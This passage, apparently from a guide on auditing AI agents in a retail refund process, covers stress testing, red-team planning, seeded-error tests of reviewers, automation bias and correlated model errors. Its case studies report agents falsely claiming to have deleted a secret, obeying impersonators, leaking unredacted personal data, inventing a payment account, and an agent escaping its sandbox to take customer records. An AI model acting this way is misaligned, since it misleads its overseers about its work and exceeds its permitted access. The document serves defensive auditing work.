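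Waymo described two changes in its filing. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information and reduces the number of requests. The retailer could copy both changes. An alarm could go off when the agent refers more than five cases in an hour, since the normal rate is fewer than two and the payment fault raises it to about eight. Staff could then mark the payment fault as known, and the agent would leave the affected payments for automatic reconciliation with the payment company. Reviewers would handle one problem instead of 160 extra cases a day.

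Nobody outside Waymo can tell from these descriptions how large a power cut the new arrangements could handle. San Francisco asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and to test those plans in exercises with public agencies, on the road where necessary. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues that after a poor response to a blackout, regulators should demand "some sort of proof" that a company can handle an earthquake.

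The commission's staff asked Waymo in May 2026 for its procedures during major disruptions, and approved an expansion of its service in August. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026) explains that the staff could consider only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the commission's requirements. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars might block its trams, but the staff ruled this outside their remit because another state department oversees safe driving on public roads. Checking a written plan provides much weaker evidence than loading the process and observing the result.

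Other kinds of load have since caused trouble. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. In November, the company paused its service there after cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). This time Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in the incident registry The Machine Record. Reducing the load early is sensible, but it evidently didn't prevent every car from getting stuck.

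Fixing one weakness in a process can leave others in place. The draft Eurocode requires engineers to choose design situations "sufficiently severe and varied" to cover whatever they can reasonably foresee, including fire, flood and repairs. For a refund process, these situations might include a payment fault, the weeks after Christmas, a day with half the reviewers off sick, and a product recall that brings in hundreds of large refunds at once.

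### When many companies are under stress together

A company that stress tests only its own process assumes that other companies are operating normally. Suppose the retailer plans to hire temporary reviewers from an agency whenever the backlog passes 100. Ten other retailers use the same payment company and have the same arrangement with the agency. When the payment company fails, all eleven call the agency on the same morning. An auditor should ask the agency how many other customers it has promised the same reviewers.

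Markets have a similar problem, which economists call herding. Suppose ten investment funds use AI agents that all sell when a share price has fallen by 5 percent. Each fund's selling lowers the price by another 1 percent, and each fund can survive a total fall of 10 percent. In a test of one fund, the price falls by 6 percent and the fund survives. If all ten sell, the price falls by 15 percent and they all fail.

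In January 2026, the Treasury Committee of the UK Parliament called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to carry out AI-specific stress tests, so that firms would be ready for market shocks driven by AI. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, replied on 1 April. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, agrees that stress tests are valuable for understanding AI but doesn't promise a separate one. The letter describes three pieces of work instead:

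- **Scenario analysis.** The Bank is working out a range of plausible effects of AI on the economy and on core financial markets, so that its existing stress tests will cover them.
- **Cyber and operational tests.** It is working to add AI scenarios to the exercises that financial firms already do.
- **Simulations.** With partners abroad, it is studying when AI trading agents might herd and make a market shock worse. The work could also explore how to design the agents' objectives to prevent this.

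Breeden rejects the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. The evidence available in April suggested that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, though the Bank expected the risk to increase, perhaps rapidly. That is a fair reason to start with simulations, which can include many firms at once and do no harm. But if the simulated agents all run on one model with the same instructions, they may herd more than real ones would. To make the simulation realistic, the Bank would need to know which models and instructions firms use.

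### How far the comparison with bridges holds

The bridge engineers' factor of 1.4 is based on measurements, and the Transportation Research Board reproduces the figures behind it. Before a test, the engineers assume that a bridge's strength has a standard deviation of 10 percent of its average. After a successful test, they reduce this to zero because the bridge has just carried the load. To estimate traffic loads, they weighed moving trucks and extrapolated the results to 75 years, which gave a maximum load on one lane of 1.79 times a standard design truck.

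AI-powered processes have no such figures. An agent's answers vary and its model can change overnight, so some uncertainty about its strength always remains, whereas a bridge that carried a load on Monday will almost certainly carry it on Tuesday. The record of loads is also short. The retailer may have counted its orders for ten years, but the number of cases that reach reviewers depends on the current agent and prompt, which may be a month old. Even a company with a long record can meet loads that are missing from it. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo expands, its cars keep encountering situations they have no set response for.

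A single event can also increase load and reduce strength. The San Francisco power cut increased demand for remote help and shut down some of Waymo's own facilities. A slow order database could make the agent refer more cases and make each review take longer. Dividing normal capacity by abnormal demand would then overstate the factor of safety.

So the retailer has no good reason to copy 1.4 from bridges, or to feel safe with 1.5. It can choose a scenario and a recovery time instead. Suppose it wants to clear the backlog from a two-day payment fault within five days. If reviewers can clear c cases a day, they need:

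2 × (200 − c) ≤ 5 × (c − 40)

This gives a capacity of about 86 cases a day, or a factor of 2.1. Reducing the load may be cheaper. If the retailer can settle enough payments automatically to cut referrals during the fault from 200 a day to 100, the current reviewers will end the second day with a backlog of 80 cases and clear it in four days.

The procedure carries over better than the numbers. Auditors can still define the limits beforehand, add load in steps, return to normal between steps and stop at an agreed point. The result applies only to the loads and version they tested, and extending it to heavier loads carries the same risks as forecasting rare failures from a small sample.

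The auditors can find the refund software's limit by overloading a copy until it fails, then restoring it and repeating the test. Bridge engineers can rarely break a bridge to find its strength. But the auditors can't test the reviewers this way, and the reviewers' limit matters most here.

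## Red-teaming the whole process

Faults and overload usually happen by accident, but a fraudster looks for the weakest point in the refund process and attacks it. Auditors imitate such people by red-teaming, a planned attempt to make a system fail or misbehave. Red-teamers who test a model alone usually try to get forbidden text out of it, such as instructions for making a weapon. When they test a process, they target the places where one part relies on what another sends it without checking. They succeed only if the attack has a real effect, such as money reaching the wrong account.

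| Target | What the red team tries to do | Proof of success |
|---|---|---|
| Handoffs | Get a false claim into the summary that reviewers read | A reviewer approves a refund that the order record doesn't support |
| Permissions | Get the agent to pay more than $500 without a review | The payment reaches a test account |
| Identity checks | Collect another customer's refund | The money reaches the wrong test account |
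| Memory | Leave a note that changes how the agent treats later customers | A second test customer gets the wrong refund |
| Staff | Persuade a support worker to overrule a refusal | The payment goes out |

Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 products. Its paper *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple attacks on a whole system often work better than sophisticated attacks on its model. In one video-processing product, an outdated piece of ordinary software could have given an attacker access to internal systems, a weakness that testing the AI model would not have revealed.

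The definition of a successful attack can greatly change the result. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI bank agent into sending money to recipients its rules didn't allow. Uchibeke then replayed the 4,371 attacks on 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. At the three levels where the rules allowed some recipients and forbade others, the agents made a payment in 28,521 of 76,842 runs but sent money to a forbidden recipient in only 140. Counting every payment as a successful attack would have given a success rate of 37 percent instead of 0.2 percent. Having an AI model judge the transcripts would also have been unreliable, since one of the two AI judges missed 36 percent of the confirmed successes, so the auditors of the refund process should read the payment records.

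### Planning the attack

The red team takes its goals from the failure analysis. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting with the harm and working back to the ways an attacker could cause it. For a refund process, the team would start with a mass leak of bank details, then move on to payments to the wrong person and refunds for goods that customers never returned.

Each goal needs a precise test. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GreyZone*, a benchmark for automated red-teaming services, define every test by six items, which also make a good template for an audit:

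| Item | Example for the refund process |
|---|---|
| Application | A copy of the process with the current model, prompt and tools |
| Starting state | 500 invented customers and their orders |
| Rule | The agent may send a customer's data only to that customer |
| Attacker's goal | Make the agent e-mail one customer's data to another |
| Attacker's limits | Can write and attach files as a customer; has no staff login; gets 200 tries |
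| Check | A program searches all outgoing mail for the invented data |

The attackers choose their own methods within those limits. The program that checks the result should be separate from any attack tool, because such a tool may report successes that never happened.

Before testing starts, the retailer and the red team sign rules of engagement, which state what the team may attack, when and how. The payment company, the e-mail company and the model's supplier own parts of the process, so the retailer needs their permission to include those parts.

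Written rules aren't enough to contain an automated attacker. WorkOS, which sells software infrastructure to developers, said in November 2026 that an AI agent had taken customer records from one of its internal sales tools. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) reports that a researcher came forward and said the agent had left its isolated test environment while running security benchmarks. The researcher had not meant it to touch WorkOS. The bulk retrieval that WorkOS noticed came five days after the first confirmed access. The retailer should block an automated attacker's network access to everything except the test copy, and have a person watch while it runs.

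The refund manager, the head of security and one person on each shift should know the dates of the test. The person on shift can then halt the test, or stop a colleague from calling the police. Reviewers and support staff shouldn't know the dates, because they would be unusually careful on those days. But they should know that such tests take place, and the retailer shouldn't use the results to punish individuals.

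The team tests anything that could leak data on the copy, with invented customers. If it also tests payments on the live service, it uses small sums and bank accounts that the retailer owns, so a successful theft only moves the retailer's own money. The team stops at once if:

- a real customer's data appears in a result
- money reaches an account outside the test
- a real customer's refund is delayed by more than a day
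- an attack program contacts a system that isn't on the agreed list

Microsoft's team records the system, actor, steps, weakness and impact for each finding. Auditors should also record the model version, the prompt and the number of tries, including unsuccessful ones. The actor need not be hostile. A worried customer who writes three times about the same mug may get three refunds without intending fraud, so the red team should play confused customers as well as thieves.

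After a repair, the team repeats the original attack, tries variations on it, and runs a batch of ordinary requests to check that the repair hasn't made the agent refuse honest customers. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of attack and repair, partly because a repair can introduce new risks. Feffer and Sinha (2024) warned in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". The term would also apply to an exercise without stated goals or a retest.

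### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) is one of the most detailed published accounts of an attack on working agents. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents. Each agent had its own virtual machine, with e-mail, stored files, access to the chat service Discord, and a shell in which it could run almost any command. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it. The paper presents eleven case studies of what went wrong.

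In one case, a researcher who wasn't the agent's owner e-mailed it a secret and later asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting e-mail. After repeated requests, it reset its own mail program, which cut off its access to the mailbox, and reported that the secret was gone. The owner then checked the mailbox on the provider's website and found the message still there. A refund agent could similarly tell a customer that the money is on its way when no payment has left the bank. Red-teamers would miss such failures if they relied on the agent's own report.

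In another case, a researcher changed the display name on a chat account to the name of the agent's owner. In the channel where the agent and the researcher had already been talking, the agent compared the account's permanent ID with the owner's and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted its stored files and let the researcher reassign administrative access. The refund process may have the same weakness if customers can start a request by e-mail and continue it by chat, so the red team should test every switch between channels.

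Another agent refused to reveal a social security number when a researcher asked for it directly. When the researcher asked for the whole e-mail instead, the agent sent it with the number, bank details and medical information unredacted. The agent had apparently reacted to the wording of the request. A safer check would examine the outgoing data, however the request is worded.

The agents also resisted many attempts to manipulate them. One rejected instructions that a researcher had hidden in encoded text and in an image. More than a dozen messages with fake signs of authority also failed to persuade it. Another had shown a researcher private e-mails but refused to alter the stored records. An agent refused to forge the sender's address on an e-mail, despite several attempts to make the request seem harmless.

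Some of this resistance was weaker than it looked. Two agents received an e-mail saying that an impostor had taken over their owner's chat account. They rightly dismissed it, but they checked the claim by messaging that same account, which an impostor would have controlled. Each also treated the other's agreement as confirmation, although both relied on the same account. Two AI checkers in the refund process could make the same mistake if both trusted the agent's summary.

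Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, and one example is enough to show that. They didn't try to estimate how often the failures happen or document every unsuccessful attempt, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from the study. Readers also can't use it to rank the two models, because the agents had different owners, histories and attackers. The failed attacks are weak evidence of safety, since several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded.

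The agents also had far more power than most businesses would allow. They could rewrite their own instructions, and no rule limited their use of tools. A refund agent with a few narrow tools couldn't delete its own files, but it could still accept a false name and pay the wrong person.

### A shop tested by its customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes a longer test with money at stake. For about a month, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Its customers were mostly Anthropic staff, who immediately tried to make it misbehave.

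The shop lost money. Staff talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. Claudius also sold other metal cubes at a loss, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it announced a plan to end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Overnight and into the next morning, it claimed to be a human who would deliver goods in a blue blazer.

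Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for harmful instructions, so a red team that tested only those requests would have passed it even though it was giving away its stock.

Anthropic reported on a second phase in December, again under the title *Project Vend* (2025). By then the company and Andon Labs had made many changes:

- **Models and instructions.** They moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and rewrote the prompt.
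- **Tools.** Claudius got a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. It could also collect payment before ordering.
- **Procedures.** Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before it made an offer.
- **Other agents.** One acted as chief executive and set targets, and another designed and ordered merchandise.

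Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the shop expanded to New York and London. But staff could still mislead the agents. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. Claudius offered an employee security work for less than California's minimum wage. It also believed an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee had become the actual chief executive. Anthropic later gave the agent to reporters at *The Wall Street Journal*, who found ways to get free goods.

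Anthropic considers the procedures among the most effective changes. This is plausible, because an agent that looks up an item's cost is less likely to sell it at a loss. But the changes overlapped, so the data can't show how much of the improvement came from the procedures rather than from better models, tools or prompts. Anthropic also notes that staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals, so discounts might have fallen even if the agent had stayed the same.

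The chief executive agent illustrates the difficulty. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects the shop may have become profitable in spite of the chief executive. Both agents ran on the same model, so they shared many blind spots.

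The retailer can avoid this confusion by recording its red team's attacks and replaying them on versions of the process that differ in one respect. To judge a new model and a new payment check, it needs four versions: one with neither change, one with each change alone, and one with both. Replays can't show how an attacker would adapt to the new defence, so the team should also try new attacks on the final version.

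Andon Labs has since opened shops and cafés that AI agents manage, with human employees for the physical work. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tested one of its agents, Vendo, which was buying supplies for a conference. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that told it to treat a request as official. But when dozens of requests came in at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. The refund team should therefore repeat some of its attacks while the process is busy, because tests during quiet periods may miss such failures.

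### Larger tests in 2026

Several groups have tested agents on a large enough scale to estimate how often attacks succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants hid instructions in material that an agent would read during its work, such as an e-mail or a web page. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Attack success rates across the 13 models ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

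Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the exact rates matter less than the test conditions. The attackers could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. An attacker who can respond to the agent over several turns, as any refund customer can, might succeed more often.

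Automated services make such tests cheaper, but they miss a lot. In *GreyZone*, which appeared in November, four services attacked ten real applications, including a banking assistant and an online shop. Each service succeeded in between 21.0 and 25.4 percent of cases, as confirmed by separate programs. At least one service succeeded in 18 of the 46 scenarios. In the other 28, the agent may have been secure or the services may have been poor attackers. A retailer faces the same uncertainty when a single service reports no weaknesses. It can reduce that uncertainty by planting a known weakness in the test copy and checking whether the service finds it.

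The most encouraging result came when Uchibeke reran the bank attacks with a defence outside the model, a fixed program that checked each payment against the rules before it went out. None of the 69,297 runs sent money to a forbidden recipient, and 25,370 still made payments, so the check wasn't blocking everything. Uchibeke's company develops the check, but the method is sound because the model, prompt and attacks were the same with and without it. The runs came from only 790 attackers' sessions, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.38 percent on the failure rate per session.

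This supports moving the retailer's $500 limit from the prompt into the payment tool. But that change wouldn't stop the thief who sends back an empty box. That refund goes to a genuine customer's own account and may be well under the limit, so a check on recipients and amounts would let it through.

### Scoring what the red team finds

A long list of successful attacks may reflect very few weaknesses. In Uchibeke's test, two of the 790 sessions produced half of the payments to forbidden recipients. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a higher count may be largely one attack repeated many times. The auditors can group the attacks by the repair that would stop them. If one change to the mail login would block 400 attacks, those attacks count as one weakness.

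They can then score each weakness on severity, ease and reach. Severity is the harm from one success, for which the retailer already has four classes. Ease depends on the skill, access and number of tries an attacker needs. Reach is the number of customers or the amount of money that an attacker could affect before something stops the attack. Three invented findings might look like this:

| Weakness | Severity | Ease | Reach |
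|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an attachment makes the agent e-mail out the customer file | Catastrophic | Some skill; works once in 100 tries | Every customer |
| The agent refunds an empty box | Major | No skill; works almost every time | One order per parcel, but anyone can repeat it |
| A false complaint makes the agent send a second apology letter | Minor | No skill; works one time in three | One customer |

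Severity should decide the order of repairs, with reach and ease of exploitation separating weaknesses of similar severity. The retailer should therefore start with the first weakness, even though it is the hardest to exploit. Multiplying the three scores could hide its priority, as it did with the risk priority number.

An attack that works only once in 100 tries can also be a serious threat, because an attacker can keep trying. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, calculate that a 1 percent chance per try becomes a 98 percent chance of at least one success over 392 independent tries. The figure of 392 comes from an earlier study that compared two ways of getting past a model's restrictions. One appeared to succeed 89 percent of the time and the other 31 percent, but the first had 392 tries at each request and the second had one. Auditors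 should therefore report the number of tries with every success rate. Limiting the tries also helps. At 1 percent per try, an attacker with only five tries would succeed about 5 percent of the time, unless the attacker could open more accounts.

A success rate under attack is not a failure rate in ordinary use, because red-teamers choose their requests to cause harm. To estimate the effect on the retailer's limits, the auditors need another figure:

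wrong payments a day = attacks a day × success rate

Suppose a fraud succeeds 30 percent of the time and someone tries it once every five days. It causes about one wrong payment every 17 days, far below a limit of two a day. But attacks can increase much faster than ordinary mistakes, because people repeat and share what works. If the method spreads on a forum and 100 people a day try it, the same success rate produces 30 wrong payments a day, 15 times the limit.

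## Testing human reviewers, second models and alarms

A person who reviews large refunds, a second model that checks the agent, or an alarm can still catch an attack or a mistake that gets past the refund agent. Auditors should assume that each of these safeguards catches only the share of mistakes it caught in a test. The fault tree includes a guess that reviewers miss 20 percent of the agent's mistakes on large refunds. Auditors can replace this guess with a measured rate by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers approve.

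### Planting 100 bad refunds

Over 20 working days, the auditors add five bad refunds a day to the queue. With about 40 real cases, this makes 45 a day, well within the 60 that reviewers can clear. The reviewers approve 38 of the 100. If the agent misjudges 1 percent of large refunds, the new estimate is:

0.01 × 0.38 = 0.0038, or 0.38 percent of large refunds

At 40 large refunds a day, a wrong one gets through about once a week, instead of once every 12 days. The 95 percent interval for the miss rate runs from about 29 to 48 percent, which means one wrong refund every five to nine days. Even at the lower end, wrong refunds get through at almost three times the process's limit of one in 1,000.

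The total can hide large differences between kinds of mistake. The 38 misses might break down like this:

| Planted mistake | Planted | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary shows that the refund breaks a rule, such as the return deadline | 60 | 12 (20%) |
| The summary itself gives a wrong price | 40 | 26 (65%) |

The reviewers see only the summary, so they can catch a wrong price only if it looks odd for the product. If half of the agent's real mistakes are wrong prices, as assumed in the fault tree, the overall miss rate is 42.5 percent. More training would hardly help, but the retailer could put the customer's original receipt on the review screen. The auditors could then plant another 40 wrong prices to see whether reviewers use the receipt.

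A reviewer who rejected every refund would catch all the planted mistakes, so the auditors also need to measure wrong rejections. A second clerk can work out the right answer for each real refund the reviewers rejected.

### Realistic seeds that do no harm

The best mistakes to plant are the agent's own past ones, with new names, dates and amounts. A tester who invents mistakes may make them too obvious or use the same round sum in all of them.

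Airports have long tested baggage screeners by inserting stored images of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real baggage, a practice called threat image projection. Screeners find out at once whether they caught the fake, and supervisors track their scores. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of the fakes. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged 34 percent to be flawed or implausible. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot such flaws can score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

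The auditors can check whether their seeded mistakes look real by mixing 20 of them with 20 real past mistakes and asking someone who knows the queue to tell them apart. If that person gets far more than half right, the seeded mistakes differ from real ones in some way that the reviewers could also learn to recognize.

Several precautions keep the seeds from doing harm:

- As in the overload test, approving a planted case can't trigger a payment. The auditors check this block with one case before planting the rest.
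- The seeds belong to invented customers. Otherwise a rejection might leave a fraud warning on a real person's account.
- The auditors keep a list of the seeds and remove them from the retailer's refund totals.
- They plant nothing on days with more than 55 real cases, because seeds would then delay customers.

As with red-team tests, reviewers should know that the retailer plants mistakes, and the results are a poor basis for judging individuals. If two reviewers each get 50 planted mistakes and one misses 15 while the other misses 23, the gap could be chance, because equally careful people would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. Under European Union rules, airport screeners who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. Retraining is a reasonable response to a long record of misses, but punishing reviewers for a few would encourage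 them to reject anything unusual, which would hurt honest customers.

### Rare mistakes are easier to miss

At an error rate of 1 percent, the whole review team sees one bad large refund every two and a half days. People miss a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too. Some researchers think people stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, while *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues that their attention drifts.

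Reviewers may miss a larger share of errors as the agent improves, because they find errors less often. Suppose the agent's error rate on large refunds falls from 1 percent to 0.25 percent, and the reviewers' miss rate rises from 38 to 60 percent. Wrong refunds that get past review then fall from 0.38 to 0.15 percent of large refunds. That is a reduction by a factor of about 2.5, instead of the factor of four if the miss rate had stayed at 38 percent. The auditors should therefore measure the miss rate again after any large change in the agent's accuracy.

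Planting mistakes also changes the behaviour that auditors want to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. Only 10 percent of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T among 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback on the extra ones, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. A later experiment suggested that the students improved because Ts seemed more common, with or without feedback.

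With five seeds a day, about one case in eight in the refund queue is bad, compared with one in 100 normally. The reviewers' usual miss rate may therefore be higher than 38 percent. One seed a day would change the queue less, but the auditors would need 100 working days to plant 100. The retailer could instead keep planting a few mistakes indefinitely, so that the measured rate would describe the reviewers' normal working conditions.

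Permanent seeding might also help reviewers catch real mistakes, but only mistakes that resemble the seeds. When Becker and colleagues used two kinds of target, the benefit for each depended on how often the extra displays contained it. A retailer that planted only wrong amounts might do little to help reviewers notice refunds to the wrong person. Seeding may also increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets had this effect while improving detection, though Becker and colleagues saw no such increase. Students searching for letters are very different from clerks reading refund requests, so the retailer would have to measure the effects on detection and false alarms itself.

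The retailer could instead assign a second reviewer to every large refund. That would require 80 reviews a day and the team can do only 60, so only the 20 largest refunds could get a second review. According to Becker and colleagues, studies also disagree about whether a second searcher reduces the low-prevalence effect.

### Automation bias

Reviewers of an AI agent's work also risk automation bias, because the agent has already proposed an answer. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence against it. A refund reviewer can make either of the two kinds of error that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes: errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem that the system didn't flag.

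The effect can be large. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions and chose the error rate, so the figures can't be used to predict accuracy in a clinic. But they suggest that the retailer can't rely on hiring experienced reviewers to prevent the effect.

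*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) examined a task closer to checking an agent. In the study, 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of 71 defects. In 79 percent of the failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An auditor who interviewed the refund reviewers instead of testing them could easily be reassured even if the reviewers were missing errors.

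Between the study's two rounds, participants saw how their first solutions had done. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent. Practice may explain part of the increase, because everyone received the feedback and there was no control group. Any extra vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

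Giving reviewers a better display can raise their confidence without improving their judgment. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a screen that listed a task's requirements, marked those the agent appeared to have met, and stated the agent's assumptions. Twelve people judged the agent's answers correctly 77 percent of the time with the new screen and 73 percent with the old one, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new screen and 3.6 with the old one. If the retailer adds receipts to its review screen, it should check whether the miss rate falls and give little weight to reviewers saying they like the change.

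The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra work. If a refund reviewer can approve with one click but has to fill in a form to reject, the retailer is discouraging rejections. The auditors can check for this by timing both actions.

Another remedy is to have reviewers decide on a refund before they see the agent's decision, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the methods that reduce over-reliance. The reviewers would need to see the order and the customer's message first, since the agent's summary may already contain the mistake. This procedure also lets the auditors measure automation bias directly, by counting how often a reviewer starts with the right answer and changes it to match a wrong one from the system, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) explains. If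 the auditors plant 100 mistakes with this change and 100 without it, they have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 38 to 20 percent.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that controlled studies of human oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. The published miss rates therefore justify testing the refund reviewers but are a poor substitute for those tests.

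### When a second model makes the same mistake

Aircraft designers protect critical functions with separate channels that do the same job. If the channels use different hardware or software, one design mistake is less likely to disable them all. The Airbus A310 has two different programs controlling its slats and flaps, each on its own type of processor. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects and the crew uses backup procedures. Comparing the outputs doesn't catch an error that both programs share.

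The 27 programs in the 1986 experiment mentioned earlier shared many such mistakes. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write the programs from one specification for a system that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. In the million tests that followed, 23 programs gave correct results more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 127 would be expected if the programs failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed together.

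About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, several students forgot that the angle between them can be zero as well as 180 degrees. They made this mistake independently, because the problem was easy to get wrong in that way. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one application, and that voting between versions might be useful even if it was less reliable than the theory predicted.

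AI models seem to follow the same pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents wrote in three programming languages, using models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected. Many used the wrong kind of circle in the same two conditions. Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of the average before voting came from a single program with 10,469 failures, which the other two could outvote. Voting did little against shared mistakes, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

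Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The rate was 60 percent in a set of 71 models, where random choice would give 33 percent, and 42 percent in another set of 349 models, where random choice would give 13 percent. Models from the same company tended to agree more on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A retailer therefore can't get an independent check just by buying the best model from a second supplier.

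To see what shared mistakes do to the arithmetic, suppose the agent and a checking model each get 5 percent of difficult requests wrong. The chance that both are wrong is 5 percent multiplied by the chance that the checker errs on a request the agent has already got wrong:

| Chance that the checker errs when the agent has erred | Both wrong | Per 1,000 difficult requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.25% | 2.5 |
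| 20% | 1% | 10 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 25 |
| 100% | 5% | 50 |

The 60 percent that Kim and colleagues found measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it doesn't belong in the first column. It applies if the checker calculates its own refund and the payment tool holds any request where the two amounts differ, because then only matching mistakes get through. If the checker errs on half of the agent's mistakes and 60 percent of those errors match, the rate of mistakes getting through is 5% × 50% × 60%, or 1.5 percent.

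The auditors can measure the first column directly by giving the checker 100 requests that the agent got wrong and counting how many it approves. They should add several hundred that the agent got right, because the checker's false alarms also create work for reviewers. If it wrongly objects to 2 percent of the 1,960 requests that the agent now settles alone, reviewers get 39 more cases a day and have time for only 20.

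A second model that reads the same order record will probably repeat any mistake in it, such as the faulty price field, even if another company supplies the model. The payment tool's check against the customer's receipt is more independent because it uses neither the same model nor the same record.

### When every agent leaves the problem to another

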